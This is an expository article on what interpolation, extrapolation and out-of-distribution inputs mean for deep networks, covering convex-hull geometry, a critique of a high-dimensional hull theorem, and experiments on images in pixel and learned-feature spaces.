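# Interpolation, extrapolation and what counts as out of distribution for deep networks

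## What do interpolation, extrapolation and out of distribution mean?

A deep network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, arranged in layers. Developers show it examples and adjust the parameters until its answers fit them. Researchers use three common terms when a network is applied to inputs that were not among the examples. Interpolation is prediction between known examples, and extrapolation is prediction beyond them. An input is out of distribution when it comes from a different source than the examples did.

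In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argued that once data have more than about 100 dimensions, a new input almost never lies between the training examples. Even a small grey image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 dimensions. On their account, every network now in use extrapolates, and since some of these networks outperform people, there is no need to avoid extrapolation.

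The other claim is that networks are reliable only near their training data. The scientist Gary Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* (2025), says he has argued since 1998 that networks generalize within their training distribution and tend to break down outside it. Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* says more bluntly that a model "will break down" on situations outside the training data. In its example, a network trained on a standard photo collection without sofas labels a leopard-print sofa a leopard. Newer language models solve many of the puzzles that Marcus and the textbook offer as evidence, so those examples are now weak support for the general claim, though it does not depend on them.

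Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, judges that both sides are probably right because they measure novelty differently. Most predictions are for inputs outside the region that the training points enclose but close to the much smaller set of inputs that resemble real data.

### Training and testing

Suppose a program draws pictures, each of one coloured shape, and a network learns to describe them. Each training example pairs a picture with its correct description, and training adjusts the network's parameters in small steps to reduce the error in its descriptions. The training distribution is the probability of the program drawing each possible picture. The training set is the 10,000 pictures the program happened to draw for the network.

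A network can do well on its training set without doing well on new data. *Deep Learning with Python* demonstrates this by training a network on handwritten digits with shuffled labels, so that a 3 may be labeled 7. The training error still falls because the network memorizes the pairs, but performance on other digits does not improve. Developers therefore test a network on new images from the same source, and say that it generalizes if it does well on them.

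Classical learning theory covers only the case where the training and test pictures come from the same program. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) compares this to a student whose exam contains only the types of problems that came up in class. If the test pictures come from a different program, they are out of distribution, and the classical guarantees no longer apply. The label is coarse, though, because a program that draws the same pictures in different proportions also counts as a different distribution, even though the original program could have drawn any of them. Calling a test out of distribution is therefore informative only if one also says how the two sources differ.

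### Five senses in which an input can be new

The drawing program draws circles and squares in yellow, orange or red. Their sizes are either 1 to 3 cm or 7 to 9 cm, in steps of a thousandth of a centimetre. Orange circles, yellow squares and red squares are about equally common in both size ranges. The program draws a yellow circle once in 100,000 pictures, and it never draws a red circle or an orange square.

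The factors here are shape, colour and size, and "circle" and "red" are examples of their values. When we look at combinations of values, we treat size as either small or large. When we look at geometry, we describe each picture with three numbers: shape (0 for a circle, 1 for a square), colour (0 for yellow, 1 for orange, 2 for red) and size in centimetres.

*Outside the convex hull.* The convex hull of the training set is the smallest convex region that contains all its points. Grasselli, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling*, a review of methods for simulating atoms, write it as the set of all weighted averages of the training points $x_1, \dots, x_n$:

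$$\mathrm{Conv}(X) = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i x_i \;:\; \alpha_i \ge 0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i = 1 \Big\}$$

Balestriero and colleagues use this definition, in which interpolation happens inside the hull and extrapolation outside it. They trace the two words to Kolmogorov and Wiener in the 1940s, who used extrapolation to mean predicting a random signal's future and interpolation to mean estimating its value between observations. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already adopted the hull definition, after finding no existing one in the machine-learning literature.

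In the example, an orange square of 2 cm lies inside the hull, halfway between a yellow square and a red one, although the program never draws it. The program could have drawn a red square of 8.999 cm, but that square lies outside the hull if the largest red square in the training set measures 8.998 cm, because only red squares can average to a red square.

*Far from every training example.* Marcus says in an interview with Communications of the ACM that systems work well on inputs in or close to the training set and break down far enough from it. To apply this, we have to choose a distance measure and a cut-off. For the shapes, let the distance between two pictures be their difference in size in centimetres, plus one for each step of colour, plus one if the shapes differ. Call a picture far if its nearest training example is more than 1.5 away. A 5 cm orange circle is then far, because the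 nearest training sizes are about 3 and 7 cm, even though it lies inside the hull.

In practice researchers often measure how crowded the neighbourhood is. Grasselli and colleagues describe a method that finds the $k$ training points nearest to a new input and computes the density

$$\rho = \frac{k-1}{M\,V}$$

where $M$ is the number of training examples and $V$ is the volume of the ball that holds the neighbours. The method computes that volume in the data's intrinsic dimension, the number of independent quantities that it takes to describe the data. In models that predict the energies of atomic arrangements, this density tracks the size of the errors. How closely it does so varies with the system and the model.

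*Outside the support.* The support is the set of inputs that the training distribution can produce, however rarely. The 5 cm circle, the orange square and the red circle are outside it. In a small experiment in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024), networks that had seen only the inputs 0 and 1 all predicted well there, but each behaved differently on the values in between. The paper calls those values extrapolation, but they are interpolation by the hull definition, since anything between 0 and 1 is a weighted average of the two. *Learning to Extrapolate* (2023) also uses "extrapolation" for inputs outside the support, such as objects at a scale that training never contained.

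Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, separately tested changes of frequency and changes of support on transformers (the type of network behind language models) that learned to write short arithmetic programs. With the support held fixed, training on programs that varied in both structure and behaviour gave about 19% success at the first attempt, against about 10% for training sets chosen for one kind of variety. Performance fell by more than 30% when the test required program structures from outside the support. However, the experiment trained on programs within a fixed radius of the centre of a map of all programs and tested on those beyond it. A ball is convex, so every test program was also outside the convex hull on that map, and the drop cannot be attributed to the change of support alone.

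Some inputs are in the support but rare. Yellow circles have a probability of 0.00001 in training, so a training set of 10,000 pictures has about a nine in ten chance of containing none. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) argues that prediction often requires extrapolation even for points inside the support. Aaronson and colleagues measure the difficulty by the smallest ratio of training probability to test probability among events that are reasonably common in the test. If the test program draws yellow circles half the time, the ratio is 0.00001 to 0.5, or 1 to 50,000, and the number of examples that their guarantee requires grows at least 50,000-fold. At a ratio of zero, where the test contains things that training could never produce, there is no guarantee. Rarity has to refer to a kind of picture, because any exact picture, specified to a thousandth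 of a centimetre, is improbable.

*An unseen combination of seen values.* The red circle is new, although red and circles are both familiar. *AnyGoal* (2026), a study of networks that predict the effects of a robot's actions, distinguishes the support of each factor, which is the set of values it takes in training, from the joint support, which is the set of combinations that occur in training. In an unseen combination of this kind, each value is in its factor's support, but the combination is outside the joint support. Two networks can give the same outputs everywhere in the joint support and different outputs on these combinations, so accuracy in training does not determine what a network does on them.

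The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of factors. For example, dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes described in *On (Emergent) Systematic Generalisation and Compositionality in Visual Referential Games* (2020), combines 3 shapes, 6 sizes, 40 orientations and 32 positions on each of two axes, which makes 737,280 pictures.

Some authors reserve "out of distribution" for new values and treat new combinations of familiar values separately. For a model trained on the letters APPL, *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) classes PALP as a compositional test and APPY as an out-of-distribution test. Both are out of distribution on the definition used above, because PALP puts the training letters in a new order and APPY includes a new letter.

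### The example in a table

The table assumes a training set of 10,000 pictures that contains no yellow circle and no red square larger than 8.998 cm.

| New picture | Outside the convex hull | Far from every example | Outside the support | In the support but rare | Unseen combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange circle, 2 cm | no | no | no | no | no |
| Red square, 8.999 cm | yes | no | no | no | no |
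| Orange circle, 5 cm | no | yes | yes | no | no (the size is new) |
| Orange circle, 20 cm | yes | yes | yes | no | no (the size is new) |
| Orange square, 2 cm | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Red circle, 2 cm | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Yellow circle, 2 cm | yes | no | no | yes | yes |

The yellow circle is both rare and an unseen combination. It is rare because the program is unlikely to draw one, and unseen because none of the pictures it happened to draw has one. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) studies cases like this, where rare features each occur in training but very probably never together. If two independent features each appear in one example out of a thousand, both appear together in one out of a million.

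The answers in the hull and distance columns also depend on how the input is encoded as numbers. Averaging the sizes of a 3 cm circle and a 7 cm circle gives a 5 cm circle. Averaging their pixels gives a solid disc with a paler ring around it, so in pixels the 5 cm circle is not between the two. Freeborn retells an experiment in which Marcus trained a network to copy its input, using only even numbers, and found that it failed on odd ones. On the number line, 7 lies between 6 and 8. In binary, every even number ends in 0 and 7 ends in 1, so 7 is outside the hull. Whether an input is in the support does not depend on the encoding, but a network's design can make some departures from the support harmless. *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* notes that a network whose structure ignores position will treat a shifted shape predictably even if no shape appeared in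 that position during training.

### The "interpolation regime"

Machine-learning papers also use "interpolation" in a sense unrelated to where a new input lies. A model is in the interpolation regime when it fits its training data with zero error. Balestriero and colleagues warn against confusing this with their geometric definition. The phrase often appears in work on "double descent". As Freeborn summarizes it, a network's error on fresh data first falls as the network grows, then rises around the size at which it first fits the training set perfectly, then falls again. A network that describes all 10,000 training pictures correctly is in the interpolation regime, but it may still fail on a circle of 20 cm.

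### Why the distinction matters for learned goals

Suppose designers reward a robot for collecting red shapes in a world drawn by a program, and every red shape the program draws is a square. A robot that collects only red squares then earns the same reward as one that collects any red shape. Collecting red shapes is the intended goal, collecting red squares is a proxy goal, and a red circle is a distinguishing situation, meaning one in which pursuing the proxy does markedly worse by the intended goal. Plentiful data should outweigh whatever a network was predisposed to learn, but a million more pictures would include no red circle, so the predisposition decides which goal the robot learns. In an example from Aaronson and colleagues, the top-left pixel of every training photo of a cat or dog happens to be red. The rule "name the animal" and the rule "name the animal, but swap the answers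 if that pixel is not red" fit the data equally well but give opposite answers on a photo where the pixel is yellow. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) proves two theorems about this problem. If the training distribution gives every possible input some probability, enough examples will eventually reveal any difference between two candidate rules. If it leaves some inputs out, there are problems on which every learner fails for some target rule, however many examples it receives. Rare inputs are a lesser obstacle than missing ones. If the program drew red circles as often as it draws yellow ones, ten million pictures would contain about a hundred of them, and a robot pursuing the proxy would lose reward on each one.

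## Is every new input outside the convex hull of the training data?

In the claim that deep networks always extrapolate, extrapolation means handling an input outside the convex hull of the training data. Balestriero and colleagues made this claim to counter two beliefs they considered misconceptions: that the best algorithms work because they interpolate well between training examples, and that most tasks call for interpolation. They support it with a geometric argument about how many examples it takes to enclose a new input, and with experiments on standard image collections that count how many test inputs fall inside the convex hull of the training set.

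In *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, Yousefzadeh (2021) had already reported experiments in which no test image from MNIST or CIFAR-10 was inside the convex hull of that dataset's training images. MNIST contains small grey images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photos in ten classes such as cat, truck and airplane.

### How a point comes to be outside

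A point is outside the hull if it goes further than every training example in some direction, where a direction can be any weighted sum of the measurements. Suppose the training examples are people described by height and weight. A new person who is taller than all of them is outside the hull. So is a person who is neither the tallest nor the lightest, but whose height in centimetres minus weight in kilograms exceeds everyone else's. Two measurements allow only a limited variety of weighted sums. A CIFAR-10 photo consists of 3,072 numbers, which allow an enormous variety, and a new photo is outside the hull if it exceeds every training photo on just one of these sums. Yousefzadeh tests for membership in this way, by looking for a flat surface that separates the new image from all the training images.

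### The calculation for a ball

The size of the effect is easiest to work out for points scattered evenly through a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions. Suppose there are $N$ training points and a new point $x$ at distance $r$ from the centre. A flat surface through $x$, at right angles to the line from the centre to $x$, cuts the ball in two, and the piece that doesn't contain the centre is called a cap. If no training point falls in the cap, they all lie on the other side of the cut, so $x$ is outside their convex hull.

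The cap is small. Write $u$ for the direction from the centre to $x$, so that $x = ru$. Any point $z$ in the cap is at most 1 from the centre and reaches at least $r$ in the direction $u$, which gives

$$\|z-x\|^2 = \|z\|^2 - 2r\,(z\cdot u) + r^2 \;\le\; 1 - 2r^2 + r^2 = 1 - r^2$$

The whole cap therefore fits into a smaller ball of radius $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ around $x$. Volume grows with the $d$-th power of the radius, so the cap holds at most $(1-r^2)^{d/2}$ of the volume. The chance that any of the $N$ training points falls into it is at most $N$ times that share:

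$$P\big(x \in \mathrm{Conv}(X)\big) \;\le\; N\,(1-r^2)^{d/2}$$

Almost all points in a high-dimensional ball also lie near its surface. The share within distance $r$ of the centre is $r^d$, which is about 0.5% for $d = 50$ and $r = 0.9$. For the remaining 99.5% of new points, the cap holds at most $0.19^{25}$ of the volume, or about $9 \times 10^{-19}$. With a billion training points, the chance that their convex hull encloses a given one of these new points is at most about one in a billion. A billion examples therefore enclose under 1% of new points. Repeating the calculation with $r = 0.98$ shows that enclosing half of new points would take more than $10^{34}$ examples.

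Sharper estimates in *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues, 2018) put the cap's share for $d = 50$ and $r = 0.9$ between $2.2 \times 10^{-20}$ and $2.6 \times 10^{-20}$, roughly 40 times smaller than the bound above.

### The theorem in the paper

Balestriero and colleagues rest the geometric part of their case on a theorem for the same setting, points spread evenly through a ball. They credit it to Bárány and Füredi (1988) and give it as follows:

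$$\lim_{d \to \infty} P\big(x \in \mathrm{Conv}(X)\big) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } N > 2^{d/2}/d \\ 0 & \text{if } N < 2^{d/2}/d \end{cases}$$

In 50 dimensions this formula gives a threshold of about 671,000 examples, but the cap calculation shows that a training set some 1,500 times larger still encloses under 1% of new points. A single value of $d$ cannot refute a statement about a limit, but the cap argument works in the limit too. If the number of examples grows as $N = c^d$, for any fixed $c$, we can choose $r$ close enough to 1 that $c\sqrt{1-r^2}$ is less than 1. Then the bound $N(1-r^2)^{d/2}$ equals $(c\sqrt{1-r^2})^d$, which goes to zero as $d$ grows, and so does $r^d$, the share of points nearer the centre. The hull therefore encloses a vanishing share of new points. The theorem's threshold grows more slowly than $c^d$ with $c = \sqrt{2}$, so the theorem's claim of interpolation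 above that threshold is wrong.

The mistake seems to come from confusing whether a new point lies outside the hull of the data with whether all $N$ points are corners of their common hull, so that none lies inside the hull of the others. Bárány and Füredi studied the second question. They proved that all the points are almost certain to be corners when $N$ is slightly below $2^{d/2}$, and that this is almost impossible when $N$ is somewhat above it, since a single enclosed point is enough to make it fail. In 50 dimensions $2^{d/2}$ is about 34 million. Somewhat beyond that size, at least one of the points should be enclosed by the others, while any particular new point is still almost certain to be outside. Balestriero and colleagues discuss the all-corners question later in their paper and link their theorem to an earlier conjecture about it, which makes the confusion more likely. Laura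 Ruis (2021), in a blog post that reproduces the paper's simulations, quotes a version of the theorem with the same threshold for points from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. That version also overstates how likely interpolation is, as the next table shows.

The other half of the theorem, which predicts extrapolation, follows from the 1988 result. If no point in a sample lies inside the hull of the rest, a new point from the same source will also be outside. Correcting the error strengthens the case for extrapolation when the data come from a ball, because Bonnet and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed to enclose most of a ball grows roughly as $d^{d/2}$, which is faster than any exponential. *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi, 2019) shows that in high dimensions, about $(d/2x)^{d/2}$ points enclose a share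 $e^{-x}$ of the ball. It also reports that Pivovarov had found the same kind of threshold for training points on the surface of the sphere.

### Other shapes of data

A ball is especially hard to fill with the convex hull of training examples because its whole surface is curved. Other distributions require fewer examples, but still far more than anyone has.

| Source of the training points and the new point | Examples needed to enclose most new points | For $d = 100$ |
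|---|---|---|
| Evenly from a ball | about $d^{d/2}$ | $10^{100}$ |
| Evenly from a cube | about $2.136^d$ | $10^{33}$ |
| Gaussian in every coordinate | about $e^{d/2}$ | $5 \times 10^{21}$ |
| For comparison: the theorem as Balestriero and colleagues give it | $2^{d/2}/d$ | $10^{13}$ |

Dyer, Furedi and McDiarmid derived the figure for the cube in *Volumes Spanned by Random Points in the Hypercube* (1992). The Gaussian figure comes from Bonnet and colleagues, who recover a result of Pivovarov's. *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (2020) extends the question to other convex bodies and again finds that exponential growth is necessary.

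Dyer and colleagues also extend the cap argument to any distribution. A point's depth is the smallest probability on one side of any flat cut through it. The chance that $N$ examples enclose the point is at most $N$ times its depth. They then show that the converse nearly holds for a broad class of distributions on a cube. Once $N$ exceeds the inverse of a given depth by a modest factor, the hull almost certainly contains every point at least that deep. For these distributions, depth therefore comes close to determining how many examples are required.

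They also consider training points that sit only at the corners of the cube. Surprisingly few random corners, about $1.213^d$, are enough for their convex hull to cover nearly all of the cube's volume. A new corner is still outside the hull, because no average of other corners can produce it. An image made only of pure black and pure white pixels is such a corner, so it is inside the hull of a set of such images only if the set contains an identical copy, even when the hull covers almost the whole cube.

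The growth rates in the table are for large $d$ and can be well off when $d$ is small. In seven dimensions $e^{d/2}$ is about 33, but in the simulations by Balestriero and colleagues it took about 250 Gaussian points to enclose half of the new ones, on Ruis's reading of their plot. The formula therefore underestimates the number of points needed in that case. By the Gaussian rule, ten trillion examples would be enough for data of about 60 dimensions, but the true number of dimensions is probably lower.

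### A curve can need as many examples as a cloud

Real data are not spread evenly through a ball. Images may well have a low intrinsic dimension even though each consists of thousands of numbers, so one could expect new images to fall inside the hull.

Balestriero and colleagues simulated data in a handful of dimensions, with 500,000 trials for each estimate, to measure how many examples are needed to keep a constant chance that their convex hull contains a new point. For a Gaussian cloud that filled the whole space, the number grew exponentially with the number of dimensions. It also grew exponentially when all the data lay on a single bent curve, even though the curve's intrinsic dimension is 1, meaning that one number fixes the position of each point. When they placed a four-dimensional cloud in higher-dimensional spaces without bending it, the number of examples needed did not change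 as dimensions were added.

They conclude that the relevant quantity is the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains all the data. A straight line in a thousand dimensions has a one-dimensional hull, so a few examples will enclose most new points on it, but a curve that bends in every direction has a thousand-dimensional hull. Ruis found the same pattern in all three cases, with far fewer trials for the curve.

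A circle shows why bending matters. One number, the angle, describes every point on it, yet a new point on the circle is always outside the hull of the training points, however many there are, because a straight line between two points on a circle runs inside it. If the training points are one degree apart, a new point halfway between two neighbours is outside the hull by about 0.004% of the radius. Hull membership is all or nothing, so this point counts as extrapolation just as one ten radii away would.

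### Images as pixels

Balestriero and colleagues tested real images from MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet, a collection of over a million photos. They reduced each image to between 1 and 147 numbers, either by keeping only a patch from the centre or by blurring and shrinking the whole picture. With both methods and all three collections, the share of test images inside the hull fell exponentially as the number of dimensions rose, and became negligible long before that number reached the full size of the images. The largest patches contained only 19% of the numbers in an MNIST image, 5% in a CIFAR image and less than 1% in an ImageNet photo.

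The results for patches carry over to whole images. If an image is a weighted average of training images, its central patch is the same weighted average of their central patches. So if the patch is outside the hull of the training patches, the whole image must be outside the hull of the training images. An image can also be outside when its patch is inside.

The decline was steeper for some datasets than for others. The paper attributes this to ImageNet patches lying close to a flat space of fewer dimensions than CIFAR patches do, with MNIST patches needing the most dimensions. The simulated curves would also lead us to expect this.

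Yousefzadeh measured how far the CIFAR-10 test images lie outside the convex hull of the training set. The hull has the full 3,072 dimensions and a diameter of 13,621, in units of pixel brightness. The test images are 1% to 27% of that diameter away from the hull, and 10% on average. Two training images are 4,838 apart on average, and the closest pair are 701 apart. Yousefzadeh calls the extrapolation moderate. Random points in the same space lie farther from the hull of other random points, so the training images give some information about where the test images will be.

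The point in the hull nearest to a test image is usually a blend of a few training images, 26 in one example. These blends tend to be poor pictures. The first CIFAR-10 test image is a cat, and the four training images with the most weight in its blend are a cat, a car, a deer and a dog (Yousefzadeh, 2022, *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space*). When Yousefzadeh replaced every test image with its nearest point in the hull, a trained network's accuracy dropped from above 90% to 33%. Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021), in *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*, write that most of these blends would be hard for a person to classify without seeing the original.

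### Learned features

The convex hull may be more informative when computed on a network's internal descriptions of images than on their pixels. A network turns an image into a series of these descriptions, made up of numbers called features, and its last layer only has to draw flat boundaries between classes in the final one. Several researchers have suggested that networks interpolate in the space of these features, even if they do not do so in pixel space.

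Balestriero and colleagues compared three ways of turning an image into 512 numbers: multiplying the pixels by random weights, passing them through an untrained ResNet18 (an 18-layer image-recognition network), and passing them through a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. They picked 10, 20 or 30 of the 512 numbers at random and counted the test images inside the hull. The training sets had 50,000 images for MNIST and CIFAR and a million for ImageNet.

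| Test images | Numbers kept | Inside hull, random weights | Inside hull, untrained network | Inside hull, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 83% | 94% | 95% |
| MNIST | 20 | 12% | 21% | 52% |
| MNIST | 30 | 0% | 0% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 10 | 89% | 88% | 92% |
| CIFAR | 20 | 41% | 23% | 21% |
| CIFAR | 30 | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 10 | 81% | 91% | 90% |
| ImageNet | 20 | 48% | 30% | 26% |
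| ImageNet | 30 | 22% | 3% | 1% |

With 10 features, most test images are inside the hull, so the claim that networks always extrapolate does not hold in spaces that small. With 30 features, almost none are. Training the network did not bring more test images inside the hull on CIFAR or ImageNet. On ImageNet with 30 features, 22% were inside with random weights and 1% with the trained network. MNIST is a partial exception, with 14% inside, though that figure varied by about 12 points. The paper suggests that learned features are distributed more like a Gaussian cloud than pixels are. This roughly fits the Gaussian rule above, under which 30 dimensions require at least 3 million examples, about three times as many as ImageNet has.

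Thirty features are a small part of 512, but as with the patches, restoring the other 482 could only push more images outside the hull. The 30 features were chosen at random, however, and a better choice might give a different count. Yousefzadeh's experiments partly address this because they used all 64 features in the final description computed by a 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. All the test images were outside the hull, both in those 64 features and in the 4,096 numbers that the network computes just before them.

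Being outside the hull matters less in those features than in pixels, however. In the 2022 paper, Yousefzadeh compared each test image's distance from the hull with its distance from the nearest decision boundary, where the network's answer would change. The cat image was 0.5 from the hull and 2.5 from the boundary. The hull was closer than the boundary for 78% of test images. Moving every test image to the nearest point of the hull in feature space did not change the network's accuracy, while the same move in pixel space had cut it to 33%. These results come from one network and one collection of images, so the pattern may not hold for others.

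Two-dimensional plots of learned features can make new points appear to lie among the training points when they are outside the convex hull. Balestriero and colleagues applied eight common plotting methods to the corners of a high-dimensional cube. Every corner is outside the hull of the others, but the plots showed many corners surrounded by their neighbours.

### What follows from the geometry

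Not every new input is outside the hull. Whether one is depends on the number of training examples and the dimension of the smallest flat space that holds the data. Yousefzadeh and Mollick studied a dataset of credit applications from FICO, which has more examples relative to its dimension. When they trained on 80% of it, only 54% of the test cases fell outside the hull, at an average distance of 1.5% of the hull's diameter. They note that deep networks have shown no clear advantage over simple models on such data, and suggest that the advantage of deep learning may lie in extrapolation. Comparing two kinds of data is weak evidence for this, because they differ in many other ways.

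For images and other data with hundreds of dimensions, there is solid evidence that practically all ordinary test inputs fall outside the convex hull of the training data. This is true of images both in pixels and in learned features, yet networks classify more than 90% of ordinary test images correctly. Being inside the hull therefore cannot explain why networks succeed on these images. Hull membership also cannot explain which ones they misclassify, because practically all of them are outside.

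Balestriero and colleagues go further and say that extrapolation doesn't indicate how well a network will generalize. Their evidence supports this for whether an input is inside the hull, but not for how far it is from the hull. Yousefzadeh and Mollick cite experiments by Webb and colleagues on visual analogies, in which networks tended to do worse the farther the test objects were from the hull of the training objects. Being inside the hull doesn't guarantee success either, as the drop to 33% on blended images shows.

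Hull membership also fails to identify the inputs on which a network should not be trusted. Grasselli and colleagues note that in high dimensions the hull test labels most points as out of distribution and computing the hull becomes impractical. A new CIFAR-10 photo of a cat is outside the hull of the training photos, and so is a handwritten digit. A network trained on those photos will usually name the cat correctly, and it may call the digit a cat with just as much confidence. Yousefzadeh proposes to distinguish such cases by separating moderate extrapolation within the scope of the training set from extrapolation beyond it, but concedes that an exact line is hard to draw, since a change of background can greatly change a picture's pixels without changing what it shows. Marcus's claim that networks break down far from their training data concerns inputs like the digit, so the number of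 cat photos outside the hull has no bearing on whether it is true.

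## Does leaving the convex hull make an input novel in a way that matters?

Networks label most new photos correctly even though practically all of them lie outside the convex hull of the training photos. Whether a photo is inside the hull depends on how it is encoded, so one possible explanation is that pixel values are the wrong encoding to use.

### How the hull depends on the description

Whether a point lies inside the hull can depend on how we describe the data. Measuring circles in inches instead of centimetres makes no difference, because the hull and the new point scale together, but a nonlinear change can move a point from inside the hull to outside it. Suppose the training set contains circles of 3 cm and 7 cm. A 5 cm circle is halfway between them, so it is inside the hull. If we instead describe each circle by its size and the square of its size, the training circles become (3,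 9) and (7, 49), and the 5 cm circle becomes (5, 25). The point halfway between the training circles is (5, 29), so the 5 cm circle is now outside the hull. The second number adds no information, since we can calculate it from the size.

This works in any number of dimensions. If we add to each image's description the sum of its squared pixel values, every new image is outside the hull unless it is identical to a training image, because the average of several different images always has a smaller sum of squares than the average of their sums of squares. If we instead describe each image only by its average brightness, nearly every new image is inside the hull. The only exceptions are images darker or brighter than every training image.

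Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, applies the point to the activations inside a network. Two neurons might respond to a single quantity, such as size, each with a bell-shaped response curve that peaks at its own preferred value. If the training set consists of two sizes and the test set consists of the sizes between them, every test value is inside the hull on the line of sizes. In the plane whose axes are the two neurons' activities, the line becomes a curve, and every test value is outside the hull.

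For example, suppose one neuron responds most strongly to 4 cm and the other to 5 cm, and each neuron's activity is $2^{-d^2}$, where $d$ is the distance in centimetres from the size it responds to most. The training sizes are 4 cm and 5 cm, which produce the activities (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). Both pairs add up to 1.5, and so does every weighted average of them. A size of 4.5 cm produces an activity of 0.84 in each neuron, for a total of 1.68. Every size between 4 and 5 cm gives a total above 1.5, so its activities are outside the convex hull of the training activities.

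The same mismatch affects methods for estimating how uncertain a network's predictions are. *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer* (2023) tests hull membership in the network's learned features, so some points inside the hull of the training inputs count as extrapolation. It also replaces the yes-or-no test with a graded measure, because a network may still predict reliably for a point just outside the hull.

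### A smaller description of a network's features

Bonnasse-Gahot tested whether a trained network's features have a simpler description, as the activities of the two neurons do, and whether new images fall inside the hull in that description. The networks were small. Some were fully connected, with three hidden layers, and others were convolutional, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. Each learned to classify either MNIST digits or CIFAR-10 photos and had 128 neurons in the last layer before the output.

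To find the simpler description, Bonnasse-Gahot used an autoencoder, a second network that learns to reproduce its input after compressing it in a narrow middle layer. The autoencoder learned to reproduce the 128 activities from only 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers. Bonnasse-Gahot then fed the reconstructed activities into the unchanged final step of the original network. If accuracy stayed the same, those few numbers had kept the information the network needed to answer. In a trial run on artificial data with a known intrinsic dimension, accuracy stopped improving once the middle layer reached that dimension, as expected.

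For the digits and photos, 4 to 8 numbers were enough to keep the original accuracy. The photos seemed to need more than the digits, and the more accurate networks needed fewer. With so few numbers, almost all test images were inside the hull of the training images. With 16 numbers, about half were inside. Bonnasse-Gahot concludes that the networks were interpolating, even by the definition that Balestriero and colleagues use.

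The 16-number case had plenty of test images both inside and outside the hull, so the study could directly compare the effects of hull membership and distance. It measured the distance from each test image to its nearest training image, then fitted a statistical model that used this distance, hull membership and their interaction to predict whether the image was labeled correctly. Distance was the main predictor. Images closer to the training set were more likely to be labeled correctly, whether distance was measured in the 16 numbers or the original 128. Being inside the hull helped in some experiments, but not reliably.

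Some of the distance measures did not show this pattern for fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10. Bonnasse-Gahot points out that these networks classify poorly and regards the exception as consistent with the main finding, since better networks showed a stronger link between distance and errors. But the exception also limits the finding. Distance in a network's own features is only as informative as those features, so it may not be a useful warning of errors when the network has learned badly. In addition, one of the measures, the distance to the nearest training image of the correct class, can't be computed for a new image unless its class is already known.

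Hull membership is somewhat informative on simpler data. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda, 2020) tested three classical methods, none of them a deep network, on 109 tabular datasets and scored their predictions with F1, a measure of classification quality whose maximum is 1.

| Method | Score inside the hull | Score outside the hull |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.82 | 0.78 |
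| Support vector machine | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Random forest | 0.88 | 0.82 |

The gaps are consistent but modest, and the comparison does not separate the effect of being outside the hull from the effect of being far from known examples. Barbiero and colleagues note that a point just outside the hull but close to known examples may be easier to predict than a point inside it where examples are sparse.

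### Chollet's local generalization

Bonnasse-Gahot presents these results as support for a view that François Chollet set out earlier. In *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet starts from the manifold hypothesis, which holds that natural data lie on a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of raw inputs. Almost none of the possible 28 by 28 grids of grey values look like digits. The ones that do are connected, so we can morph one digit into another through small changes, and nearly every step still looks like a digit. Averaging the pixels of two digits usually does not produce a valid digit, because the straight line between them leaves the surface.

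On this account, training gradually shapes the network's function until it roughly follows the surface, and the network then handles a new digit by relating it to nearby training digits on the surface. The network can interpolate along the curved surface in this way even if every new digit lies outside the convex hull. This works only where training examples cover the surface densely, and dense coverage is especially important near the boundaries between classes.

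Chollet calls this ability local generalization. He contrasted it with the "extreme generalization" of people, who can plan for situations unlike anything they have experienced, in *The limitations of deep learning*, a 2017 post on the Keras Blog. For example, he wrote that a network would need thousands or millions of trial launches to learn to land a rocket on the moon, while people can work out a solution from physics and succeed after one or a few attempts. He also wrote that no amount of data would let a deep learning model turn a product description into working software. Networks now do this routinely, so either their generalization is not local or "local" covers much more than it seemed to in 2017.

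Chollet has since extended the idea to language models. In a passage quoted in *Francois Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning*, he describes them as stores of programs and says they can interpolate both within and between programs. He maintains that this interpolation still yields only local generalization and that it explains why the models need so much data. A forum user objects that the difference between a weak and a strong learner may be one of degree, as between earlier and later models in the same series. Extending the claim to language models also makes it harder to test. People can judge whether two photos look alike, but there is no agreed measure of the distance between two programs in a model's internal space. Without one, any success on an unfamiliar task can be attributed to a nearby program. The claim gives a definite prediction only if researchers choose the measure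 before seeing the results.

### What Balestriero and colleagues can reply

Balestriero and colleagues had already addressed the argument from intrinsic dimension with their simulated curve, and they found most test images outside the hull in just 30 learned features. A network's final step sets its boundaries in the full set of features, all 128 in Bonnasse-Gahot's networks. The original network doesn't use the autoencoder's eight numbers, which come from a second network that Bonnasse-Gahot trained afterwards.

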